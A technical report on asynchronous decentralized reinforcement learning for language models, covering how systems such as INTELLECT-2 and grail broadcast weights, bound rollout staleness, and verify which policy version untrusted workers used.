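# Checking which policy version produced a rollout in asynchronous decentralized reinforcement learning

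## Asynchronous reinforcement learning with outside workers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems, where a program can do the scoring. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts. In decentralized reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model itself but has outside machines produce the attempts, often machines owned by people it doesn't know. The developer keeps updating the model while these machines work, so their copies are always slightly out of date. It therefore has to establish which version of the model produced each attempt it receives.

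### Basic terms, with one small task

An example task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. A solver who forgets the overlap gets 53.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are tokens, the fragments of words and numbers that it generates one after another. A rollout is one answer that the policy generates for a task, together with its score, called the reward. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a decentralized system, which the company Prime Intellect used to train a model of the same name. In that training, a correct answer received 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.0003 for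 every token by which the answer's length differed from the length requested in the prompt. A correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over would have received 0.7.

INTELLECT-2 trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm introduced by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same task, 16 in INTELLECT-2, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25, ignoring the length penalty. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of -0.25. (The original algorithm also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards.) Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is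 zero and the group provides nothing to learn from. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups and kept requesting answers until it had a full batch with nonzero advantages.

Each round of training slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion of them. Each round of its training used 4,096 rollouts (16 answers to each of 256 tasks) to adjust the weights eight times, and then the new weights were published. The exact weights published after a given round are a policy version, or checkpoint. If versions are numbered in order, version 42 might solve the divisibility task 5 times in 16 where version 41 solved it 4 times, and many of their answers would be similar.

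For every token in an answer, the model also computes a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers from which it predicts the next token. In the example, the hidden state after "33 + 20 −" makes "6" likely to follow. Generating an answer is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. Once the text exists, anyone who holds the weights can run the model over all of it at once and recover every hidden state in a single pass, called prefill. This makes checking an answer faster than generating it, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that their verification is up to 100 times faster.

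Workers usually run the model in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only 7 bits for the fraction. Between 1 and 2, its values are 1/128 apart, so rounding can erase a small change to a weight, such as one from 1 to 1.003.

### Letting generation and training overlap

The simplest schedule is synchronous. One set of machines generates rollouts with policy version 42, stops, trains on them to produce version 43, and starts again. Every rollout comes from the policy it trains, which researchers call on-policy training. The drawbacks are idle time and the need for hardware that can both generate rollouts and train.

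One-step asynchronous training splits the machines into two pools that work simultaneously. While the training pool turns version 41 of the policy into version 42, the generating pool produces rollouts with version 41. Those rollouts then help turn version 42 into 43, so they are one step old when used. *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch post for the run, names Tülu 3 and Llama 4 as earlier models trained this way. The scheme works inside a single data centre because the new weights reach the generating machines almost immediately.

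Sending a 32-billion-parameter model to scattered machines over the public internet took a good part of a training round, so INTELLECT-2 overlapped the broadcast with training and rollout generation. While the trainer turned version 41 into 42, version 41 was still being sent to the workers, which were generating rollouts with version 40. The trainer then used those rollouts to update version 42 to 43, so they were two versions behind. A rollout's staleness is the gap between the version that produced it and the version it is used to train.

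Before the main run, the team tested whether the gap harms the model by repeating an existing synchronous experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Rewards rose along the same path as in the synchronous experiment, which is decent evidence that small delays do not harm a small model. Jaghouar and colleagues used a delay of two steps in the full-size run and call for further investigation of longer delays.

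### Why outsiders get the generating

Most of the compute goes to inference (running the model to produce rollouts). INTELLECT-2 used on average about 4.5 times as much compute on inference as on training, a ratio that Jaghouar and colleagues elsewhere round to 4 to 1. Discarding uninformative groups raises the ratio further, because workers have to generate replacements. In TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, the developers of a second system, grail, put inference at more than 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning. The two figures agree (4.5 parts in 5.5 is 82%), but they may not be independent, because Templar Research's *grail-v0*, the post that describes grail's design, cites INTELLECT-2 as its evidence for the ratio.

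Generation is also easy to split across machines. Machines working on different tasks don't need to exchange data with each other, whereas machines that share a training update must constantly exchange large amounts. Generation also needs less memory, because the machine holds the weights but not the gradients and other data that an update requires. According to Prime Intellect, a computer with four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards was enough to take part in training the 32-billion-parameter model. Slow machines could also contribute, because the launch plan gave them tasks with low limits on reasoning tokens so that they would finish at about the same time as the fast ones.

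### Trainer, worker and validator

Jaghouar and colleagues ran INTELLECT-2 for two weeks and published their report in May 2025. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and the gains were modest. The score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and the score on a test of instruction-following fell slightly. A trusted cluster, the trainer, updated the policy and published each version. Community contributors' machines, the workers, downloaded a version, generated answers, computed the rewards and uploaded the results. Trusted machines called validators then checked the uploaded files, or a random sample of them, and the trainer read only files that had passed. A worker whose file failed was removed from the pool and penalized.

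grail divides the work in much the same way, but it was built for Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and its own rules for earning, and grail was one of them. Its workers go by the name of miners, and its validators are nodes of the network, whose verdicts set the miners' pay. The trainer remained in the developers' hands. On the live network grail trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, for 100 windows of about six minutes each, and the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from about 3% to 41%. A 7-billion-parameter model followed, on Bittensor's test network only.

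INTELLECT-2 checked rollouts before training on them, but grail's trainer was already learning from a window's rollouts while validators were still examining them. A bad batch from a miner with a good record could therefore influence one window before anyone noticed. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilize learning in its experiments.

grail also shows how little a developer can know about the machines at the other end. Miners were free to rewrite the software. One A100, a data-centre graphics processor, produced about 128 rollouts per window with the default program, and the best miner delivered more than 7,000. Templar Research infers many processors and custom code, which is probably right, but it is an inference. From the trainer's side there were only the files.

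### The problem, and three ways a rollout can be wrong

Suppose the trainer has published every policy version up to 42, and a worker submits a file with a task, an answer, a reward and a claimed version, say 41. The worker may state the version, or it may follow from the step for which the worker submitted the file. The trainer has to decide whether the weights of version 41 generated the answer. It has those weights, and it can recompute the reward because it has the program that checks answers. But its only record of the worker's computation is what the worker chose to send.

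The text of a rollout is weak evidence of which policy version produced it. Because sampling is random, the same version can give different answers to the same prompt, and a sensible solution is about as likely under version 40 or 42 as under version 41. Regenerating the answer and comparing the two would often reject honest workers, because graphics processors of different makes round arithmetic differently, and one changed token early on can change the rest of the answer. Both systems therefore require the worker to send an activation fingerprint with the text. This is a short code computed from the hidden states, which a validator can compare with the hidden states from its own prefill.

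A rollout can fail to meet the trainer's requirements in three ways, and the check serves a different purpose in each. Suppose the trainer is about to update version 42 and accepts only rollouts from version 40 or later.

A rollout may be late but correctly labelled. For example, a worker on a slow connection may still be running version 37 and label its file 37. The trainer can detect this without a fingerprint by comparing the label with the current version number, and it discards the file. The worker has then wasted the electricity it used to generate the rollout, which gives it a reason to label its next late rollout with a newer version, such as 41.

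A rollout is mislabelled when a worker generates it with one published version of the policy and submits it as another, such as generating with version 39 and submitting it as version 41. This can happen by accident, when a download fails and the software keeps using the old weights. It can also be deliberate. Miners in the first version of grail stopped generating while they downloaded new weights, so a miner who skipped the download could have kept generating. The trainer has both versions and could in principle test the rollout against each. But the two versions are only two small updates apart, and a check that tolerates ordinary differences between GPUs might also accept a mislabelled rollout.

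The remaining fault is a rollout from weights that the trainer never published. The worker may have run a smaller model, a version 41 that it altered for its own purposes, or a quantized copy, which uses fewer bits for each number so that it takes less compute to run. The trainer has no copy of these weights to compare the rollout with, so it can only find that the claimed version does not fit. A smaller model should be far easier to catch than version 39, because its hidden states are very different from those of version 41. But if the worker changed the weights of version 41 only slightly, the result could be as close to version 41 as version 42 is. Any weights that the worker runs in place of the claimed version, whether an old version or its own, are a substituted version.

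### Where the two systems stand in late 2026

It is not clear that either system still takes rollouts from strangers. Under30CEO's *AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up With Prime Intellect's Raise* (2026) reports that Prime Intellect raised $130 million in its latest funding round at a $1 billion valuation, has annualized revenue near $100 million, and sells open, decentralized infrastructure on which customers train their own agents. But "decentralized" can mean hardware spread over several providers under contract, which would not require checking anonymous workers. The INTELLECT-2 run remains the documented case of Prime Intellect training on rollouts from machines it did not trust.

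grail lost its developer. Covenant AI, the company that ran it, announced on April 9, 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), its founder Sam Dare accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a system that he presented as nobody's, and said that Covenant's work on decentralized training would continue elsewhere. Steeves rejected the allegations. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, an analysis from the trading firm FalconX, lists grail among the three subnets that Covenant abandoned and adds that the company sold all its subnet tokens.

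The code is public, so a revival without Covenant was possible. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026), a trade story from three days after the announcement, reported that miners were organizing to restart all three subnets, including grail's, subnet 81. About a week after the exit, the newsletter writer macrozack reported in *From crisis to conviction* that Steeves had relaunched subnet 3, where Covenant had trained its largest model, but did not mention subnet 81. No later report has surfaced of grail training a model again, on Bittensor or elsewhere. This is weak evidence that grail has stopped training, because a small subnet can run for months without press coverage, but grail's published results all date from before the exit.

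## How new weights reach the workers

A worker can generate with a new policy version only after downloading it, so even an honest worker lags behind the trainer by at least the time a broadcast takes. INTELLECT-2's model is 62 GB in BF16, and the trainer had to send a new copy every round.

### Sending the whole checkpoint with SHARDCAST

INTELLECT-2 used SHARDCAST, a library that Prime Intellect wrote for sending large files over ordinary web connections. The trainer cuts each checkpoint into pieces called shards and streams them to relay servers, which pass them on to the workers. A worker fetches the first shards while the trainer is still uploading the later ones, so upload and download mostly overlap. Once the worker has all the shards, it joins them into one file.

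Each worker chooses its own relays. It first requests a dummy file from every relay to get an initial estimate of each relay's bandwidth and success rate. It then picks relays at random, with probability proportional to success rate times bandwidth. If one relay delivers 400 Mb/s and never fails, and another delivers 300 Mb/s but fails a third of the time, the products are 400 and 200, and the worker sends two thirds of its requests to the first. The worker updates these estimates as it downloads, and a correction makes it retry neglected relays occasionally. If every worker used the fastest relay, they would crowd onto it and slow each other down. Jaghouar and colleagues report that random choice works better even without crowding, because it lets a worker use several connections at once.

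The relays keep only the last five versions, mainly to save disk space. The trainer would usually reject rollouts from older versions anyway. A worker can still use an older version if it has kept a copy on its own disk.

A broadcast took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, a rate of about 590 Mb/s. In the first of the two main experiments, which asked for shorter answers, a training round took about 22 minutes, and the trainer had a full batch of checked rollouts about 22 minutes after a broadcast ended. A version published at minute 0 therefore reached the workers by minute 14 and yielded a batch at minute 36. The trainer began new rounds at minutes 22 and 44, so the batch was too late for the first and eight minutes early for the second. If the weights had arrived instantly, the batch would have been ready at minute 22, and the rollouts would have been one step old instead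 of two. In the second experiment, which asked for longer answers, the batch took 29 minutes and the round 21, so the batch was ready at minute 43, one minute after the round that needed it was due to start. Even with instant delivery, the trainer would have had to sit idle until the batch was ready to use rollouts one step old.

Prime Intellect decided against letting workers pass shards to each other, although this would have taken load off the relays. Peer-to-peer transfer would have required a way to check each shard separately, since any peer might send a bad one. It would also have shown workers each other's network addresses, which a hostile participant could use to flood them with traffic. With relays under its own control, Prime Intellect could also limit how many requests each address made and set firewalls to admit only machines currently in the pool. The drawback is that all the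 weights pass through servers that one company runs.

### What the checksum establishes

A worker that generates with damaged weights risks the same penalty as one that cheats, so it needs to check its file. SHARDCAST uses SHA-256 for this, a function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file gives a different number, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same number. The trainer computes the number for each new checkpoint and sends it to the relays with the checkpoint's other details. The worker computes it again from the file it has assembled and compares the two.

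If they differ, the worker discards the file and moves on to the next available version. It doesn't retry the same version, because Jaghouar and colleagues expect a second download to finish too late to be useful. Their timings support this. A second 14-minute download would end at minute 28, and the first files typically appeared about ten minutes after a broadcast, so most workers that retried would have submitted their first rollouts just after the batch filled at minute 36.

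A matching checksum gives an honest operator good reason to believe that the worker holds the published weights, if the relays are trustworthy. The relays deliver both the weights file and the reference checksum, so a relay could replace both without being noticed. This mattered little in INTELLECT-2, where Prime Intellect controlled the relays.

The published checksum gives the trainer no evidence about which weights a worker ran. A worker can download version 41, confirm the checksum, and then generate with version 39 or a quantized copy of 41. Requiring workers to send the checksum back would not help, because the trainer has published it and anyone can copy it. The trainer could instead ask for the SHA-256 of the file combined with a fresh random string, which a worker could compute only with access to the file. But this would show only that the worker had the correct weights, and it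 could still generate with different ones loaded in memory.

### Sending only the values that changed

grail's schedule left less room for a full download. A 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 takes up 14 GB, which needs 280 seconds at 400 Mb/s, so a miner downloading the whole model each time would spend most of a six-minute window waiting. grail therefore used PULSESync, which Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe in full. Miahi worked at Covenant AI, so the results are the developers' own.

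PULSESync works because about 99% of the BF16 values are identical from one training step to the next, since most updates are too small to change the rounded value. The trainer keeps the previous BF16 checkpoint in memory, compares it bit by bit with the new one, and writes a patch containing the position and new value of every weight that differs. If a weight goes from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next value BF16 can represent, the patch contains its position and 0.50390625. Storing the difference instead would require workers to add it, and rounding errors could build up over many versions. Overwriting involves no arithmetic, so a worker that starts from the exact previous version ends with the exact new one.

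The positions take up more space than the values unless the trainer compresses them. The trainer sorts the positions and stores the gaps between neighbours, so 1,000, 1,007 and 1,030 become 1,000, 7 and 23. Small gaps fit into one or two bytes, and storing them in these short formats improves compression by about 23%. A general-purpose compression program then shrinks the whole patch.

Every patch also has a SHA-256 checksum in its header, computed over the complete weights that applying it should produce. This check is stricter than a checksum of the patch file because it also fails when a worker applies an intact patch to the wrong starting version. The trainer signs a list of file checksums with its private key. grail stored its weights with a commercial cloud provider, and the signature prevents the provider, or anyone who breaks into the storage, from substituting other files.

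Miahi and Belilovsky measured the patches in six live training runs over the public internet, three with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and three with a coding model of the same size. The average upload was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB model, and the reduction stayed above 100-fold in every run. All the reconstructed weights passed the checksum. The reduction depends on the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. In a separate compression benchmark with a learning rate three times as high, it was 79-fold.

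### A worker that misses a patch

A patch works only on the version just before it. Suppose a worker has version 107, loses its connection while the trainer publishes 108, and reconnects when 109 is out. The patch for 109 lists only the weights that differ between 108 and 109. If the worker applied it to version 107, every weight that changed in 108 but not in 109 would keep its old value, and the worker would hold a mixture that the trainer never published. The checksum would not match, and the software would discard the result.

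To let such workers recover, the trainer also publishes a full checkpoint every 50 versions. In the published protocol, a worker that is exactly one version behind applies the latest patch. Any other worker downloads the most recent full checkpoint, here version 100, and applies the patches for 101 to 109 in order, verifying the checksum after each. At 400 Mb/s, Miahi and Belilovsky put the normal one-version update at 3.9 seconds, including 2.2 seconds for the download. Recovery with nine patches takes 315 seconds, and a new worker that needs only a full checkpoint takes 281 seconds.

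A brief disconnection can therefore take up most of a miner's six-minute window. Just before the next full checkpoint is due, the worker would have to apply 49 patches, which takes nearly eight minutes at the same speeds. Downloading one patch while applying another cuts recovery time by about 30%. Much of this delay looks avoidable, because the worker in the example holds an exact copy of version 107 and storage keeps the last 100 patches. It could apply patches 108 and 109 in order and be up to date in about eight seconds. The published protocol does not include this shortcut, so a miner that misses one patch has more reason to keep using the old weights and label its rollouts with the new version.

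### How much delay remains

Other groups published work in 2026 on sending updates between distant sites, mostly for companies whose trainer and workers sit in different data centres. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes patches to shared storage for the receiving site to pick up. Each patch has a manifest recording its place in the chain of versions. Before applying a patch, the receiving software checks that it follows the installed version. The trainer recalculates the previous weights by running the optimizer's last update backwards, so it doesn't need a copy of them.

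Peng and colleagues also tested the earlier PULSE method on their own machines. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a 1 Gb/s link, they report 37 to 41 seconds for PULSE and 20 to 24 for their own system. Miahi and Belilovsky's 3.9 seconds starts when the worker begins its download, while the longer figures also include building the patch, uploading it and installing it in the software that runs the model. For PULSE, the local steps account for most of the time. The hardware and training settings also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, the delay between a finished update and a worker ready to use it is probably tens of seconds.

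| System | Model size (parameters) | Sent per version | Link speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARDCAST (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 32 billion | 62 GB | about 590 Mb/s | 14 minutes |
| PULSESync (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 7 billion | 108 MB | 400 Mb/s | 3.9 seconds, worker's side only |
| AReaL-DTE (Peng and colleagues) | 30 billion | 2.5 to 2.9 GB | 1 Gb/s | 71 to 80 seconds |
| AReaL-DTE (Peng and colleagues) | 30 billion | 2.5 to 2.9 GB | 0.1 Gb/s | 8 to 9 minutes |

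Peng and colleagues calculated the AReaL-DTE delays by adding typical upload and download times to the processing time they had measured inside one cluster. Interpolating between these delays for a 590 Mb/s link gives a little under two minutes for a model about the size of INTELLECT-2. At that speed, the batch in INTELLECT-2's first experiment would have been ready about 24 minutes after publication. A training round took 22 minutes, so a one-step delay would have been nearly achievable.

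INTELLECT-2's updates would probably have been sparse enough to send as patches. Miahi and Belilovsky found more than 98% of BF16 values unchanged after eight updates, the number INTELLECT-2 made per version, even though their learning rate was ten times INTELLECT-2's. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, but *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 98% unchanged between versions of models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, and patches 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights. It also reports synchronizing a model of around a terabyte in about one second. However, its trainer and receiving machines belong to one communication group, which suits machines under a single operator but would be hard to open to strangers. All these measurements come from training with Adam, the usual optimizer, or its close variants. Nobody has shown that the patches stay small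 with Muon, a newer optimizer.

The cloud company Modal has a system called Stitch that sends patches to machines in other regions and at other providers. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by a Modal employee, illustrates the saving with a 500 GB checkpoint that becomes a 500 MB patch, though these are round numbers and not benchmark results. In Stitch, each request for a rollout lists the versions that the trainer will accept, and each response includes the version that the machine used. A small program beside the model passes the request to the model if an acceptable version is installed, applies missing patches if it can catch up, and otherwise replies that the machine is not ready. This prevents accidental mislabelling among machines that run the software as intended. An untrusted worker could alter that program and report any version, so in decentralized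 training the trainer would still need to check the reported version.

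## Which versions are accepted and how a rollout is tied to a step

A trainer either reads a rollout's claimed version from a number the worker writes on it, as in Stitch, or presumes the version from the step or time for which the worker submitted the rollout. The trainer presumes it in grail and probably did in INTELLECT-2, although INTELLECT-2's published description is incomplete on this point.

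### How a version gets attached to a rollout

In INTELLECT-2, a step is one training round, in which the trainer turns one published policy version into the next. Prime Intellect hosted a web service that returned the number of the earliest step that still needed rollouts. Each worker queried the service regularly and generated rollouts for that step. For example, if step 43 had its full batch and step 44 had half of one, the service returned 44. This design let workers join or leave during the run without interrupting training.

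A step number identifies a version only if a rule connects the two. PRIME-RL, the training framework that Prime Intellect built for the run and still develops, has such a rule. According to *Async*, a page of the framework's documentation, rollouts for step n come from version n − k, where k is a setting called max_async_level. The default is 2, which leaves time for a broadcast over the internet. With that default, step 44 would use rollouts from version 42. The earliest steps use the starting model, version 0.

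The rule that the INTELLECT-2 run followed is less clear. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the rollouts as coming from weights two or more steps old, depending on how long the broadcast took, so a worker with a fast connection might use version 42 for a given step while a slower one uses version 41. Jaghouar and colleagues also explain that a validator recomputes the hidden states, but not which version it loads. If it loads the version that a fixed rule assigns to the step, an honest rollout from a neighbouring version might fail the check. It could instead read a version number from the file, which would require the worker to have written one.

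*Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl* (kevinbdsouza, 2025), the best outside description of the code, doesn't settle whether a fixed rule ties each step to a checkpoint. It describes one folder of rollouts and one worker checkpoint per step, which would suit a fixed rule, but it also says the worker program can load the most recent checkpoint, which may not be the one the rule requires. The walkthrough is weak evidence in any case, because it relied on the language model o3 to annotate the files and wrongly describes the fingerprint code as a reward for controlling answer length. Only INTELLECT-2's validator needed the version, because the trainer computed each token's probability with its own current weights.

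In grail, the current block number on the Bittensor blockchain determines which policy version to use. Each six-minute window lasts 30 blocks, and the trainer publishes a checkpoint at the end of each window. For example, miners generate the rollouts for window 20 with the checkpoint from the end of window 19, and validators check those rollouts against the same checkpoint during window 21. Anyone who can read the blockchain can work out the current window, so miners and validators don't have to exchange version numbers.

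The schedule does not allow a miner that falls behind to submit rollouts from an older checkpoint. If its download fails in window 20, it still has the checkpoint from the end of window 18, but it can only stop working for that window or submit rollouts from the old weights as if they came from the newer checkpoint.

A written version label avoids this problem. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends rollout generation to cheap remote machines, and each worker attaches its installed version number to every rollout. The trainer accepts any version that is recent enough, so a worker that has missed an update can keep contributing for a while and still label its rollouts correctly. But the trainer depends on the worker for that label, and a validator has to keep several versions available to check it.

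StaleFlow (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), developed for clusters under one operator, labels each rollout with a policy version before generation begins. A central program called the coordinator proposes the version, and a machine starts generating only after a second program checks that the rollout will still be fresh enough when the trainer uses it. The label is reliable because the coordinator also controls which weights each machine has installed. If the machines belonged to strangers, the label would record only which version the coordinator had asked for.

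### Staleness windows

With a staleness window of S steps, a trainer about to update version v accepts rollouts labelled v − S or later. If S is 2 and the trainer is about to update version 43, it accepts versions 41, 42 and 43. ECHO-2 applies this rule when the trainer assembles a batch, and discards older rollouts.

StaleFlow applies the same inequality before a rollout starts. Suppose the window is two steps and a machine is about to start a rollout with version 41. The last batch that can include this rollout is the one that will update version 43, so the system reserves a place there. If the rollout finishes early and an earlier batch still has room, the system moves it to that batch, but it never moves a rollout to a later one. Once the batch for version 43 is full, the system starts no more rollouts with version 41, and the machine has to load a newer version. If unfinished rollouts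 hold up a batch whose places are all taken, the system abandons them after 60 seconds by default.

Reservations waste less work than discarding rollouts on arrival, but they depend on machines completing the rollouts they reserved places for. An outside worker could reserve places and then disappear, and each abandoned place would delay the batch. INTELLECT-2's counter does not require workers to commit to finishing a rollout.

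verl, an open-source training library, has a setting called staleness_threshold that looks like a number of steps but is a proportion. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the library's asynchronous mode, it limits how many extra samples the system may generate between two weight updates. In one of the page's test configurations, the trainer uses 512 samples between updates and the threshold is 0.5. The system may then generate up to 768 samples before the first update. The trainer uses 512 of them, and the remaining 256 become stale when the new weights arrive. In the next period the system may generate 768 − 256 = 512 more. A threshold of 1 gives roughly the one-step scheme described earlier, and the documentation recommends staying below 1.

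Li and colleagues point out that limiting the number of rollouts indirectly limits their age only if all the generating machines update at the same time. If an outside worker goes offline for an hour and returns with a rollout from ten versions ago, that rollout counts the same as a fresh one. Decentralized training therefore needs a limit on how old each rollout's policy version can be. Among systems for a single cluster, Li and colleagues list several that allow exactly one step of staleness and several that set no bound.

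Systems also differ in how many updates separate one version from the next. INTELLECT-2 published a version after every eight updates, so a rollout two versions old was 16 updates behind when its training step began and 23 behind at the last of the step's eight updates. grail's trainer also makes several updates per window, about 320 over 100 windows. Templar Research puts the greatest age of a grail rollout at eight updates, although the rollout is only one window behind. A limit of two versions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the weights change between versions.

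### A timeline with INTELLECT-2's numbers

Successive versions overlap in INTELLECT-2's experiment with shorter answers. As noted earlier, the broadcast takes 14 minutes, the first file arrives 10 minutes after the broadcast ends, a full batch has arrived 22 minutes after it ends, and a training step takes 22 minutes. Suppose the trainer publishes version 41 at minute 0 and starts its next step immediately.

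| Version | Published | Reaches workers | First file | Full batch | Used to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | minute 0 | minute 14 | minute 24 | minute 36 | version 43, from minute 44 |
| 42 | minute 22 | minute 36 | minute 46 | minute 58 | version 44, from minute 66 |
| 43 | minute 44 | minute 58 | minute 68 | minute 80 | version 45, from minute 88 |

Each batch trains weights two versions newer than the ones that generated it. Between minutes 24 and 36, workers submit rollouts from version 41 and download version 42 while the trainer produces version 43.

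The table also shows that the rule in the current documentation, with its numbering taken literally, cannot describe this run. Prime Intellect numbers a step by the version it produces, so step 44 turns version 43 into version 44, and with k = 2 it would need rollouts from version 42. The trainer would be ready to start step 44 at minute 44 but would have to wait 14 minutes, until the batch from version 42 was full at minute 58. Step 45 could start on time, because the batch from version 43 would be ready just as step 44 ended at minute 80, but step 46 would have to wait 14 minutes again. With such a wait before every second step, the trainer would be idle for about a quarter of the run, whereas Jaghouar and colleagues report minimal idling. The run must therefore have used rollouts from version 41 for step 44, which is two behind the version the step starts from and three behind the version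 it produces. A validator whose numbering is off by one would compare honest rollouts with the wrong weights.

The documentation may also describe a different arrangement from the one used in 2025. Prime Intellect's *Overview* now presents PRIME-RL as a framework for clusters of more than 1,000 GPUs, in which a program called the orchestrator drives generation. An orchestrator that sends requests to its own servers can know which weights they hold.

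A slow worker may still have only the old version when the counter moves to the next step. In the table, the batch from version 41 fills at minute 36, just as version 42 reaches the average worker, and the counter advances. A worker whose download takes 20 minutes doesn't have version 42 until minute 42. For six minutes, the counter requests rollouts that should use version 42, while the worker has only version 41. If its software waits, the worker loses those six minutes. If it continues with version 41 and the validator assumes the version from the step, an honest worker has submitted mislabelled rollouts. If it continues and the files carry a written version label, the rollouts are one step older, and the staleness window determines whether the trainer can use them. The published account of INTELLECT-2 does not specify which of these happened.

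### A worst-case bound

Song and colleagues derive a formula for the greatest staleness that a schedule like this can produce. It allows for a trainer that publishes only every κth version to save on broadcasts. Let B be the broadcast time, G the time that workers then need to produce a full batch, and T the length of a training step. With shorter symbols than theirs, the bound is:

maximum staleness = κ + ⌈(B + G) / T⌉ − 1

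The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the trainer publishes a version at minute 0, when the previous version is κ steps old. A batch from the new version takes at least B + G minutes to be ready, and the trainer forms batches only at the start of a step, so it uses rollouts from the previous version for n = ⌈(B + G) / T⌉ steps. The last of these steps begins n − 1 steps after minute 0, when the previous version is κ + n − 1 steps old.

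INTELLECT-2 published every version, so κ is 1. In the experiment with shorter answers, B + G is 14 + 22 = 36 minutes and T is 22. The ratio is 1.64, which rounds up to 2, so the bound is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 steps, which agrees with the table. In the experiment with longer answers, B + G is 14 + 29 = 43 minutes and T is 21. The ratio is 2.05, which rounds up to 3, so the bound is 3 steps. The bound is one step higher because B + G exceeds 2T by one minute. The trainer could have avoided the extra step by waiting for that minute, and it probably did, since Jaghouar and colleagues describe the training as two-step asynchronous with little idle time.

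Publishing less often makes the rollouts older. If INTELLECT-2 had published every second version in the experiment with shorter answers, it would have halved the number of broadcasts, but the bound would have been 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. In ECHO-2, the operator chooses the staleness window S, and the trainer publishes every S − 1 steps by default. With a window of 3, it publishes versions 0, 2, 4 and so on. Until rollouts from version 2 become available, the trainer may update versions 2 and 3 with rollouts from version 0, which are by then two and three steps old.

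Song and colleagues call the bound conservative because it assumes that no worker starts on a new version until the broadcast has reached all of them. In practice, workers with fast connections start earlier. But the bound also treats B and G as fixed, and INTELLECT-2's broadcast time of 14 minutes is an average, so a single broadcast can take longer. In the experiment with shorter answers, there were eight minutes to spare, so a broadcast would have had to take more than 22 minutes to add a step.

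The formula also describes the pool as a whole, not an individual worker that is much slower than the others or one that deliberately keeps using an old version. ECHO-2's admission rule would exclude such a worker's rollouts only if their labels were correct. Its trainer rejects badly formatted rollouts, but Song and colleagues treat open participation by strangers as a separate problem.

### Rollouts that span several versions

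A long rollout may still be unfinished when new weights arrive. The worker can finish it with the old weights, which delays the switch to the new version, or discard it, which wastes the work. Some systems instead interrupt the rollout, install the new weights and continue from the last token. verl and StaleFlow support this, and StaleFlow does it by default.

Suppose a worker generates the first 1,800 tokens of a 3,000-token answer with version 41, the next 700 with version 42 and the last 500 with version 43. No single version number describes this rollout accurately. StaleFlow labels it with the oldest version the system tolerates for it, here 41, and requires every part to come from that version or a later one. This label is safe for a staleness window because the whole rollout expires when its oldest part would. The same reasoning applies to the groups of answers that GRPO compares.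 If 15 answers to a task come from version 43 and one comes from version 41, the group's label is 41. In its statistics, verl instead reports the largest number of versions that any interrupted rollout spans, so the operator can see whether it grows.

The oldest version is a poor label for checking which weights the worker ran. A validator that loads version 41 and runs it over the whole answer would reproduce the hidden states of only the first 1,800 tokens. The fingerprints for the remaining 1,200 would come from versions 42 and 43, so an honest worker would fail any check sensitive enough to detect the difference. A less sensitive check would also miss a worker that claimed version 43 but used 41.

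A validator could check a mixed rollout if it had a list of the points at which the weights changed. In the example, it would run prefill with version 41 and compare the first 1,800 tokens, then run it with version 42 and compare the next 700, and so on. This works because the worker recomputes its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens, with the new weights before generation continues, as Li and colleagues describe. The hidden states after each switch therefore depend on the new version alone. If a worker kept the old cache to save time, its later hidden states would mix two versions, and no published version would reproduce them. Checking three segments would take up to three prefill passes instead of one, and the validator would need to have all three versions loaded or fetch them.

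Neither Jaghouar and colleagues nor Templar Research describes resuming a rollout under new weights. In grail, all rollouts in a window were supposed to come from the same policy version.

### Signed uploads and assigned tasks

The trainer also needs evidence that a file belongs to the step or window for which it arrived. INTELLECT-2's workers uploaded their files through signed URLs. A signed URL is a web address with a cryptographic signature from the owner of a storage folder, which lets anyone who has the address upload there. Each upload also produced an event on the blockchain where Prime Intellect recorded contributions, and this event prompted the validators to begin checking. Contributors had cryptographic addresses for signing transactions. Together these records can establish who submitted a file and when, but not which weights generated it.

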